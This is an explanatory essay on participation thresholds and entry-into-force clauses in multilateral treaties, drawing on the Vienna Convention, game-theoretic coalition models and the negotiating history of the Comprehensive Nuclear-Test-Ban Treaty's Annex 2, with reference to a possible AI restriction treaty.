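# Minimum participation and entry-into-force clauses in technology treaties, and how one would work for an AI restriction treaty

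## What an entry-into-force clause does

An entry-into-force clause sets when a treaty begins to bind the states that have joined it. A treaty between two countries usually takes effect once both have agreed to it. When a treaty is open to a hundred or more, the drafters have to decide how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it takes effect. This condition is called the participation threshold. Until states meet it, the treaty does not bind even the governments that ratified years earlier.

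Treaties vary widely in how long they take to enter into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took twenty months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). A treaty restricting AI development would need an entry-into-force clause built from the same legal parts.

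### From adoption to entry into force

Most of the relevant law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how treaties work. A treaty begins with adoption, when the negotiators settle the text. Every state that helped draft the text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption does not commit any state to following the treaty.

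The treaty then opens for signature. In most multilateral treaties this is a "simple" signature, which signals that the government intends to seek approval at home and for the time being commits it only to a limited duty not to undermine the treaty. A few treaties let a state join by signature alone, but the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* describes that method as rare outside two-party agreements.

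Thresholds normally count ratifications, the formal acts by which signatories accept the treaty as binding. "Ratification" can also mean domestic approval, such as a parliament's vote, and the United Nations handbook cautions against confusing the two. A parliament's vote creates no obligation toward other countries. The government must still send an instrument of ratification to the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records, and its consent dates from that deposit. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties. Signatories generally face no deadline for ratifying, so a country can go decades without ratifying a treaty it has signed.

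A state that never signed can usually join in one step by depositing an instrument of accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Whether accessions count toward the threshold depends on the treaty's text. Some disarmament treaties, including the test-ban treaty, open to accession only after they enter into force. If a state submits its instrument before then, the Secretary-General holds it and does not count it toward the threshold, according to the United Nations handbook on drafting final clauses (2003).

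The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how far apart these stages can be. The Arms Control Association counted 165 signatures but only 87 ratifications around the time the convention took effect in April 1997. Fiji had deposited its ratification on 20 January 1993, a week after the convention opened for signature, according to *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018) from the OPCW, which oversees the convention. For more than four years Fiji was a "contracting State", the Vienna Convention's term for a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty, whether or not the treaty is in force. It became a "party" only when the treaty began to bind it. The number of ratifications can also fall. Arms Control Law's *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* finds a few cases in which governments withdrew their ratifications, apparently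 while the treaty was not yet in force for anybody.

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or the negotiating states agree. International law thus sets no minimum number of parties and requires no particular countries, so the drafters may write almost any condition they like. If they write none and the states agree on none, the treaty enters into force only after consent from every negotiating state, meaning every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text.

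That default is about as demanding as a threshold can be, because it makes every negotiator a blocking state, one whose refusal alone keeps the treaty from starting. According to the United Nations handbook on final clauses, no treaty deposited with the Secretary-General has ever started under it, because universal participation is so hard to obtain. All the multilateral treaties that states now conclude and deposit with the Secretary-General contain their own entry-into-force rules.

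Article 24 also gives a treaty's threshold legal effect before the treaty enters into force. Under its fourth paragraph, the provisions on consent, entry into force, reservations and the depositary's functions apply from the moment of adoption.

### The kinds of threshold

A count clause requires a set number of ratifications from any eligible states. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, required ratification by any 65 signatories under its Article XXI, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXI Entry into Force* gives in full. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications, while a 1956 convention on slavery needed only two. Drafters choose a high number to ensure broad acceptance before the treaty takes effect.

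A clause that only counts ratifications ensures broad participation but not the participation of any particular state, since every ratification counts equally. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification needed for the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996. The United States and Russia, the only countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, had not yet ratified, according to *Disarmament Diplomacy*'s *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996). The convention would have entered into force without either. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which needed fifty ratifications from any states, is a more lasting example. By November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined it, and none of them had nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

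A named-state clause requires ratification by particular states, which the drafters may list or identify by role. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), combines such a clause with a count. Under Article IX, entry into force requires ratification by the treaty's three depositaries (the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) and forty other signatories. The test-ban treaty has no separate count. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, all 44 states listed in Annex 2 must ratify, so each is a blocking state.

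A share clause requires the ratifying states to hold a set percentage of some measured quantity, such as emissions, trade or shipping. The clause doesn't name any country that must ratify, but if one country has a very large share, the others may be unable to reach the threshold without it. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 had close to a pure share clause. It was to enter into force once governments with at least 75 per cent of the listed aid commitments had joined, provided that a companion treaty on the grain trade was in force.

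Share clauses need more drafting than count clauses because someone has to calculate the shares. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratifiers to account for two-thirds of "estimated global consumption" in 1986 but did not define that term. Before announcing that the protocol would enter into force, the Secretary-General had to obtain confirmation, based on information from the parties, that the threshold had been met. The protocol entered into force on time, but a disagreement over the consumption figures could have left the date in dispute.

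A clause that requires a minimum share usually also requires a minimum number of states, and both conditions have to be met. The Ballast Water Management Convention, which aims to stop ships from carrying invasive species between ports, needed 30 states with 35 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. After a run of ratifications in November 2015, it had 47 states but at most 34.56 per cent of the tonnage, according to *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. The convention entered into force on 8 September 2017, according to the legal database i-law.

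Some treaties set more unusual conditions. A 1991 European agreement on combined transport required eight states to ratify, at least four of them linked by continuous transport lines. The agreement that founded the University for Peace needed ten states from more than one continent. Commodity agreements often set separate shares for exporters and importers, so that the agreement can't take effect without both groups. Such conditions are more common in some subjects than in others. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, an undergraduate paper, coded 74 treaties and found that only one of the 21 on human rights required particular states or groups of states to ratify.

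### The waiting period

Many clauses set a waiting period between meeting the threshold and the treaty's entry into force. The United Nations handbook on final clauses puts this period at anything from thirty days to twelve months. The wait gives governments time to pass the laws they need and the depositary time to notify them of the coming date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no such period.

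The Chemical Weapons Convention had a waiting period of 180 days. The Secretary-General received Hungary's instrument of ratification on 31 October 1996 and announced the start of the count the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Marks Coming into Force of Convention Against Chemical Weapons* (1996). The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. During the waiting period 22 more states ratified, including China and the United States, which both deposited their instruments on 25 April, four days before it ended. Article XXI also barred the convention from entering into force within two years of opening for signature, but those two years had ended in January 1995, so the rule caused no delay.

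The table gives the conditions of ten treaties. "Ratifications" there includes accessions and equivalent acts where the text allows them.

| Treaty | Threshold | Further timing rule | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 35 ratifications | 30th day after | 23 May 1969 | 27 January 1980 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 60 ratifications | 12 months after | 10 December 1982 | 16 November 1994 |
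| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 ratifications | 180 days after; at least two years from opening | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | 60 ratifications | First day of the month after the 60th day | 17 July 1998 | 1 July 2002 |
| UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime | 40 ratifications | 90th day after | 12 December 2000 | 29 September 2003 |
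| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States and 40 other signatories | None | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states in Annex 2 | 180 days after; at least two years from opening | 24 September 1996 | Not in force |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption; parent convention's own threshold met | 1 January 1989, or 90th day after if later | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
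| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties to the climate convention, including Annex I (industrialised) parties with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 90th day after | 16 March 1998 | 16 February 2005 |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 states with 35% of world merchant tonnage | 12 months after | 1 June 2004 | 8 September 2017 |

The United Nations handbook on final clauses warns that requiring specific categories of states normally delays a treaty. The test-ban and ballast water treaties fit that pattern. But the two treaties in the table that entered into force fastest, the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both depended on large or named states, while the law of the sea convention took almost twelve years even though it required only a set number of states to join. Ten treaties are too few to establish what causes delay, but the form of the clause is unlikely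 to be the whole explanation.

### Late joiners and duties that begin later

The threshold determines when the treaty as a whole enters into force. A state that ratifies after that falls under a separate rule, often in the very next paragraph, and does not have to wait for other states to ratify. By default, under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty binds such a state on the day it establishes its consent to be bound. The Non-Proliferation Treaty follows that rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead binds late joiners thirty days after they deposit their ratifications. According to the OPCW list, Cuba deposited its ratification on 29 April 1997, the day the convention entered into force, and became a party on 29 May. Russia deposited on 5 November and became a party on 5 December. Fiji, which ratified before the convention entered into force, had to wait for 64 other states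 to ratify.

A treaty can also be in force while one of its provisions is not. Article 41 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows one state to complain to a committee that another is breaking the covenant, but only if both have declared that they accept the procedure. The covenant entered into force on 23 March 1976, but Article 41 needed declarations from ten parties and took effect on 28 March 1979. The Convention against Torture has similar provisions for complaints by states and by individuals, each with a threshold of five declarations. Drafters can use such thresholds to start a treaty with modest duties and delay a more demanding one until enough parties accept it.

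Other duties fall due by a deadline after entry into force, with no further threshold to meet. Under the NPT text from UNODA, the original parties without nuclear weapons had 180 days from entry into force to begin negotiating inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must declare its weapons and production facilities within thirty days of the convention entering into force for that party. Russia's thirty days therefore began on 5 December 1997, more than seven months after China's.

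## Deciding whether the treaty needs a threshold

Drafters who want no threshold have to say so in the text, because the default rule would let any negotiating state block the treaty by not ratifying it. They could write that the treaty binds each state from the day that state ratifies. Few environmental negotiators choose this. *Flexible Integration* (Harstad, 2006) cites a count of 297 environmental treaties, of which only 9 specify no minimum.

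The usual reason for a threshold is to prevent free riding, in which a country benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A threshold can remove the reward for free riding, but only under certain conditions, which a small game with invented numbers can illustrate.

### A game with ten states

Suppose ten identical states are considering a treaty. Joining lowers a state's payoff by 4, and each member's restraint raises the payoff of every state, member or not, by 1. If *k* states join, each member has a payoff of *k* − 4 and each outsider *k*.

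Without a threshold, a state that joins gives up 4 and creates benefits of 10, of which it receives 1 and the other nine states receive 9. Joining therefore leaves it 3 worse off, whatever the others do, so no state joins and every state gets 0. If all ten joined, each would net 6. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

Now suppose the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have ratified. If the other nine have ratified, the last state is pivotal, meaning that its decision determines whether the treaty reaches the threshold. It nets 6 by ratifying and 0 by refusing. If fewer than nine others have ratified, its ratification has no effect, and it nets 0 either way. So for each of the ten states, ratifying is never worse than refusing and is sometimes much better.

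If the threshold is six and exactly six states ratify, each member nets 2 and each of the four outsiders gets 6. No member wants to withdraw, because the treaty would collapse and that state would get 0. No outsider wants to join, because as a seventh member it would net 3 instead of 6. There are 210 ways to choose the six members, and each state prefers one that leaves it out. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) likens this sort of contest to the game of chicken. If the states choose in a known order, the first four would refuse and the other six would have to ratify.

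The table gives the payoffs when exactly the required number of states ratify.

| Threshold | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nobody joins) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

A threshold can also be too low to have any effect. With a threshold of three, each member would net −1, so no state would want to be the third to ratify.

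Even a well-chosen threshold does not guarantee that the treaty enters into force. Nobody joining is still an equilibrium, an outcome in which no state can do better by changing only its own choice, because a single ratification changes nothing if no other state has ratified. The IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements*, from the UN panel that assesses climate research, explains that joining brings a state neither advantage nor disadvantage until the treaty is one ratification short of its minimum. States can escape this equilibrium more easily with a threshold of ten than with a threshold of six, because a government that ratifies early risks nothing under ten but gives up its chance of being one of the outsiders under six.

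### What the coalition models add

Economists first studied treaty membership without thresholds. In Barrett's 1994 model, members choose their efforts jointly to maximise their combined benefit, while each outsider maximises its own. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a worked example with ten countries that share a pollution problem. With no agreement, each country nets 3,800. In a coalition of three, each member nets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. An outsider that became the fourth member would get only 5,600, so it stays out. The agreement raises the total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

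The only deterrent to leaving in that example is that the remaining members cut back their own efforts when one leaves. In a large group, a single departure does the others little harm, so they have reason to cut back only a little, and the leaver hardly suffers. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of such models and reports that typically only two or three countries join unless something else rewards membership. It lists ratification thresholds among the remedies economists have studied.

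*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) adds a threshold to a model of this family. In the model, each country that ratifies commits itself to a fixed minimum cut in pollution. No agreement of any size is stable without a threshold. Adding one makes large agreements possible, but exactly the required number of countries ratify. Such a treaty is fragile, because if any one of them refuses, the whole agreement collapses.

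Real treaties often attract more members than that. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, had well over the required number by the time it took effect. Either the extra states had reasons to join that the model leaves out, or the threshold served some purpose other than deterring free riders.

These models take the threshold as given, but in practice the states negotiate it. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, describe a three-stage game in which states set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their actions. Only some states join, just enough to meet the threshold, which keeps them from leaving. States that do not intend to sign still agree to the threshold because they benefit from the treaty it sustains. In the ten-state game, a state outside a six-member treaty gets 6, but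 would get 0 without the threshold.

The same game shows why negotiators might settle for less than full membership. If each state is equally likely to end up outside, its average payoff is 6 under a threshold of ten and 5.4 under a threshold of nine, so all should prefer ten. A state that is sure to be the outsider prefers a threshold of nine, because its payoff is then 9 instead of 6. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) similarly finds that, among unequal states, requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power over the clause can sometimes obtain a threshold that lets it free ride.

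Governments also have to ratify without knowing how much the treaty is worth to the others. Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, studies this problem and compares her results with earlier simulations in *Creating a good atmosphere* (de Meza, Black and Levi, 1993). In those simulations, states differ in how much they stand to gain, and only those above a critical level ratify. Kohnz reports that the best threshold, as a share of all states, changed little with the number of states or the cost of joining, but did depend on how widely the gains varied between states. A rough idea of which governments are reluctant, and how reluctant, may therefore be more useful to a drafter than a precise count of potential members.

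### Would the others really give up the treaty?

A threshold of ten works only if a refusal leaves every state with 0. Suppose nine have ratified and the tenth refuses. The nine can abandon the treaty and get nothing, or rewrite the clause to require nine ratifications and net 5 each. If they rewrite it, the state that refused gets 9, more than the 6 it would have had as a member, so a government that expects a rewrite will refuse. This is the main objection to relying on thresholds. The IPCC concludes that the threat not to act below the minimum has to be credible and that "in the vast majority of cases it will not be."

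Barrett calculates how far the problem extends, assuming that members decide jointly, after joining, whether to go through with the restraint. With the numbers used here, nine members would go ahead without the tenth. Eight would also go ahead, netting 4 each, and so would any number down to five, who would net 1 each. Four members would net nothing, so they would have no reason to continue. A treaty of five therefore holds together, because each member knows that the other four would stop if it left. In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of what a state loses by joining to what each state gains from one member's restraint. Here that ratio is 4 to 1, so the stable number is five.

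Five states can thus cooperate in this version without a formal threshold. Nobody joined in the simpler game because any state that did would have had to contribute, however few others joined.

The limit is no higher when the same states deal with each other repeatedly. A threat by all of them to abandon restraint for good if one cheats is not credible, because carrying it out would hurt the punishers too, and after a violation they would all prefer to negotiate a fresh start. When Barrett rules out such threats, at most five states can sustain full cooperation, as before.

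In these games, a threshold is most credible when the treaty is worth least. If joining cost 9 instead of 4, a threshold of ten would be credible, because nine members would net nothing by carrying on without the tenth. But full membership would then be worth only 1 to each state, or 10 in total, compared with 60 when joining costs 4.

One reply is that the refusing state cannot count on the other nine to stay in the treaty. Kohnz points out that in most models of this kind, the coalitions that survive a refusal are very small, so the realistic alternative to a full treaty is close to no treaty. In the ten-state game, if one refusal encouraged others until only five members were left, the first state to refuse would get at most 5, less than the 6 it would have received by ratifying. Its decision therefore depends on whether it expects the nine to stay. The payoffs do not determine whether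 they would, since a member of a nine-state treaty nets 5, the same as an outsider gets from a treaty of five.

Rewriting the clause is also harder in practice than in a model. The nine would probably need a new text and, in many countries, a new vote in parliament, and they would go without the treaty's benefits in the meantime. The freedom to renegotiate also does not always ruin an agreement. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Karp and Sakamoto in which an effective agreement can emerge even though countries cannot make long-term commitments. Countries in the model can talk, and so form beliefs about what would happen if they reopened negotiations.

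Barrett and the IPCC both suggest a more modest role for the clause, which is to help governments coordinate. Some governments are willing to act if enough others do, and a threshold lets them ratify without the risk of acting alone. This would explain why some treaties end up with far more members than they required, but accepting it means giving up the larger claim that the threshold itself stops free riding.

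These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. The nine will be tempted to go ahead whenever each of them would gain more from a treaty among nine than it would give up by joining. Whether they would depends on the problem the treaty addresses.

### When one absent state spoils the result

In the ten-state game, each member adds the same amount, so nine members achieve nine-tenths of the benefit. In a weakest-link problem, by contrast, the least careful state determines the outcome for all. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, give the examples of dykes against flooding, measures against money laundering and efforts to contain an epidemic. A limit on AI development could be a weakest-link problem if a single outsider could undo it by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run.

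In a different version of the game, every state gets 10 if all ten join and nothing otherwise, and joining still reduces a state's payoff by 4. A state that is sure the other nine will join nets 6 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it has no reason to free ride. A state that expects even one other to stay out would expect to lose 4 by joining, because partial membership brings no benefit.

The obstacle is now that governments lack confidence in each other, and a modest doubt about each partner is enough to stop the treaty. Suppose a government thinks each of the other nine has a 90 per cent chance of joining, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine join is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The government's expected benefit from joining is then about 3.9, just below the cost, so it stays out.

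A threshold of ten removes that risk. The treaty binds no state until all ten have ratified, so a ratifying state ends up with either 6 or 0, never −4. The threat to drop the treaty if one state refuses is also believable, because the other nine would lose 4 each if they rewrote the clause to go ahead without it. A threshold of six would be harmful here, since it could bind six states to a useless treaty.

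Caparrós and Finus conclude that identical states facing a weakest-link problem do not need to coordinate their policies. This conclusion relies on the states settling on the best of many stable outcomes, and a government that doubts its partners cannot assume that they will. When states are unequal, cooperation matters more, but it fails without payments between them. With well-designed payments, a treaty that includes every state can be stable.

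Most real problems probably fall between the two games, and the same comparison works for them. If each remaining member would get a benefit of less than 4 from the treaty without the absent state, those members have no reason to go ahead, and the threshold is credible. If each would get more than 4, they will be tempted to rewrite the clause.

### When a threshold helps, does nothing or obstructs

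A threshold helps most when the states are fairly alike, each would gain from the full treaty, and each would lose by acting alone. Harstad reaches a similar result for clubs such as the European Union by comparing voluntary joining with a rule under which a majority vote commits every member or none. The all-or-nothing rule does better when members are similar and each one's participation benefits the others greatly, while voluntary joining does better when members differ widely.

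If outsiders enjoy the full benefit, Harstad's formula implies that voluntary joining is better when states differ enough in what joining is worth to them, leaving aside what the others do. The gap between the most eager and the most reluctant state must exceed about three and a half times the benefit that each state gets from the others' full participation. A treaty, unlike the club Harstad models, cannot outvote a reluctant state, so a threshold that requires everyone is likely to fail at a smaller gap.

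Sometimes a threshold makes little difference. If joining cost only 0.5 in the ten-state game, each state would gain by joining alone, so the clause would affect only the starting date. Barrett argues that the ozone problem was like this for industrial countries, because the benefits of banning the chemicals so far exceeded the cost that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. A threshold does not accomplish the harder tasks, which were attracting poorer countries and stopping production from moving to states outside the treaty.

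A threshold obstructs a treaty when it requires a state that will not join. If one state's cost in the first game were 12, it would lose 2 even in a full treaty, so it would refuse, and a threshold of ten would leave everyone with nothing. Without the threshold, the other nine could have netted 5 each. Kohnz finds that when some states will never ratify, the best threshold is the lowest one that still gives the willing states a reason to ratify. In the weakest-link game, the same refusal ends the treaty with or without a threshold, because nine members can achieve nothing on their own. The nine would do better to pay the tenth state to join, since full membership is worth 6 to each of them, or 54 together, and the tenth needs only a little more than 2.

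The tenth state may hold out for much more than that. *Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama, 2026) studies this kind of bargaining in trade agreements among 80 economies. Agreements between pairs of countries can contradict one another, and fixing this takes further arrangements among groups of three. If a package of these arrangements took effect only once all 47 participants had ratified it, they would capture 92 per cent of its value. If it applied to whoever ratified, they would pay for at most 14 per cent of the package, because each could refuse and still benefit from what the others did.

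But when patient countries bargain over the terms, those essential to the package divide the entire gain among themselves. These need not be the largest economies. On Uchiyama's measure of how well the agreements fit together, the best achievable score is 0.97. Removing Germany or France leaves that score unchanged, while removing Ukraine or Costa Rica lowers it to 0.08 or less.

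## Requiring named states to join

A named-state clause puts every listed government in the position of the tenth state in the ten-state game, because one refusal leaves everyone without a treaty. Drafters accept that risk when they think the treaty would be worth little without particular countries. A ban on nuclear tests, for example, restrains few countries if the ones with nuclear weapons stay out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty started from that reasoning, and its final list named 44 states, including one that had already announced it would not join.

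### Article XIV and Annex 2

Article XIV, the treaty's entry-into-force clause, refers to Annex 2, which lists the 44 states by name. Under the annex's heading, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), a state had to belong to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, and to have formally taken part in that year's session. It also had to appear in one of two International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tables, which listed power reactors and research reactors respectively. A reactor served as a rough sign of nuclear capability, which is why Bangladesh and Peru are on the same list as the United States and Russia.

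The details of the test determined which states got a veto. The Conference had grown from 38 members to 61 on 17 June, the day before the cut-off, and the new members included Israel and North Korea. According to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations, the participation requirement excluded Iraq and Yugoslavia, which the Conference had barred during the Yugoslav wars. The United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty.

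States can do little under Article XIV if a listed state refuses to ratify. Three years after the treaty opens for signature, and again on later anniversaries, the states that have ratified may hold a conference on how to "accelerate the ratification process". They decide by consensus and cannot remove a name from the list. They cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure either, because only parties can amend, and there are no parties until the treaty is in force.

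### Who wanted the list

For the first thirty months of the talks, negotiators did little on this question beyond identifying the options. Sweden's 1993 draft required 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Australia and Indonesia suggested any 60 states. Japan suggested any 30, reasoning that international pressure would bring in the rest.

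Britain, France, Russia and later China wanted entry into force to require not only the five nuclear-weapon states but also India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple count of ratifications gave "no guarantee of adherence by all" the states that mattered for non-proliferation. France later moved towards a looser clause.

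The governments that held firm had different reasons. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Pakistan also wanted India bound, and Egypt and other Arab states wanted the same for Israel. Russia's motive is less clear, though Johnson suggests that Russia wanted to be sure China would join and doubted that it would without India. Weston explained Britain's position as a way to win over Pakistan, which would sign if a strict clause assured it that it would not be bound before India. India would then dislike being the only one left outside.

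If eight states were the target, the simplest clause would have named them. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that did this indirectly, by covering only states on the IAEA list that had no treaty obligation to forgo nuclear weapons. Many delegations disliked it. Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise the three outsiders as nuclear powers, and Egypt rejected anything that seemed to recognise Israel's arsenal. Israel, which is deliberately vague about its nuclear status, was willing to appear in a list of more than forty states but not in a list of eight. Some of the five recognised powers did not want to share their special status.

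The reactor test avoided this embarrassment by adding 36 other states to the eight. Most of the 36 ratified without difficulty, but Egypt, Iran and North Korea have not. None of these three would have been on the British list, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred them from acquiring nuclear weapons. They make up a third of the states now holding up the treaty, and they are on the list because the drafters did not want to single out the eight.

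An earlier attempt at a neutral list did more immediate damage. In May 1996 the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, included in his draft a list of 37 states that were to host certain stations or laboratories of the treaty's monitoring system. He later said he had meant it as a placeholder. Russia declared the provision final, China and Pakistan endorsed it, and India withdrew its stations from the system on 26 June.

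At a late meeting the same day, the Mexican moderator asked each delegation whether it could accept the list of 37, and only India rejected it. Johnson thinks the delegates thought the moderator was asking whether they had instructions to oppose the list, so their silence was weak evidence of how many supported it. Two days later Ramaker replaced the list of 37 with the reactor list and declared the negotiations over.

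Johnson thinks a looser clause would not have made China, Russia or Britain walk away. A former US official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the Conference missed its deadline, the five nuclear powers should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. China called other issues treaty-breaking but never this one. At the end of June, after President Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, London told Weston to be more flexible, but it was too late to make a difference. The account of the memo rests on one person's memory, and Johnson was a test-ban campaigner who reported on the talks for a group of British NGOs. But the instruction to Weston is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain would have abandoned the treaty over this clause.

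### India's objection and the vote in New York

India had proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. By 1996 it was objecting that a test ban would preserve the five nuclear powers' advantage unless they also agreed to disarm. In January it proposed that the treaty enter into force only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. The five would not accept this. On 20 June India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form.

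She also objected to the list itself as an attempt to force India to join. The list did not legally compel India to do so. Ramaker put on record that Article XIV placed no obligation on a state that stayed out, and that the conferences of ratifying states could not impose sanctions. But the list did put political pressure on India, because a listed state that declines to join takes the blame for keeping the treaty from entering into force for everyone else. Ghose said in July that countries which insisted on listing India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

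On 8 August India proposed entry into force after 65 ratifications from any states, the same number as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and apparently dropped its demand to link entry into force with disarmament. The treaty could then have entered into force without India. Other governments replied that the negotiations were closed, although the United States and China had reopened the text to settle a dispute about inspections. India carried out its threat to block the draft in the Conference, which decides by consensus.

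The treaty's supporters bypassed the Conference. On 22 August, in the last moments of the session, the Belgian ambassador used a speech of thanks to ask that the draft be issued as an official document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly with a resolution that 127 states co-sponsored, enough to deter India from pressing its own amendments. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya opposed.

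The vote bypassed India's veto in Geneva, but India could still block the treaty's entry into force because Article XIV required its ratification. Ghose told the Assembly that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later".

### Thirty years of ratifications

On 7 July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the CTBT (LiveNews.co.nz, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). By October the treaty had 188 signatures (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). But only 35 of the 44 Annex 2 states currently have ratifications in place. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

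The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, shows that ratifications by the listed states came quickly at first and then stalled. By 5 October 1999, 26 of the 44 had ratified. Later that month the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Four more listed states, including Russia, ratified in 2000, but only six have done so since, most recently Indonesia in February 2012. Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023 but remains a signatory.

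At the end of 2008 the treaty had 148 ratifications, 35 of them from Annex 2 states. It has gained 31 since then, and the Annex 2 total is still 35.

### Holdouts that wait for one another

Ratifying early should be as safe for the Annex 2 states as it was in the ten-state game with a threshold of ten. Pakistan, for example, could ratify tomorrow and still be free to test until India ratified too. Britain had counted on roughly this.

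Instead, the holdouts wait, some of them for another state to join first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) judged China very likely to ratify once the United States had. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, had suggested in 2009 that American ratification could lead India to ratify too, and Pakistan had said that it would sign once India did. Egypt and Israel tied their decisions to peace in the Middle East, and the Center expected Iran's decision to depend largely on the region's security as well.

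These links have changed little. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reports that at the September 2025 conference of treaty supporters, Egypt argued that calls to bring the test ban into force must also address universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined. Israel said its decision would depend on the regional situation and on better monitoring in the Middle East. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia pointed to the American failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification.

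The simple game leaves out the cost of ratifying a treaty that may never start. An American president would need 67 Senate votes, and Egypt would give up leverage against Israel. If a government expects another listed state to refuse regardless, it can't expect its own ratification to bring the treaty into force, so even a small cost is reason enough to wait. After India announced its refusal, before the treaty opened for signature, every other holdout was in this position. Most of the listed states that did ratify had no plans to test, so they gave up little.

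If the United States ratified, China might still follow, then India, then Pakistan. Even if all four did and Russia rejoined, the treaty could not enter into force until Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea had also ratified.

### If any 65 ratifications had been enough

Governments proposed many alternative clauses in Geneva, which can be checked against the ratifications that followed. India's clause required 65 ratifications. The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* includes an early tally of 69, made when 160 states had signed. The 65th ratification probably came in the autumn of 2000, so with the treaty's 180-day wait, India's clause would have brought the treaty into force in the first half of 2001.

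The table applies that method to the main proposals that Johnson describes, assuming that each state would have ratified when it actually did.

| Proposed threshold | Proposed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any 65 states | India, August 1996 | In force in 2001 |
| The list of 37 or, failing that, any 75 states after five years | Ramaker, June 1996 | Probably in force in 2002 |
| 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden | Not in force: China and the United States never ratified |
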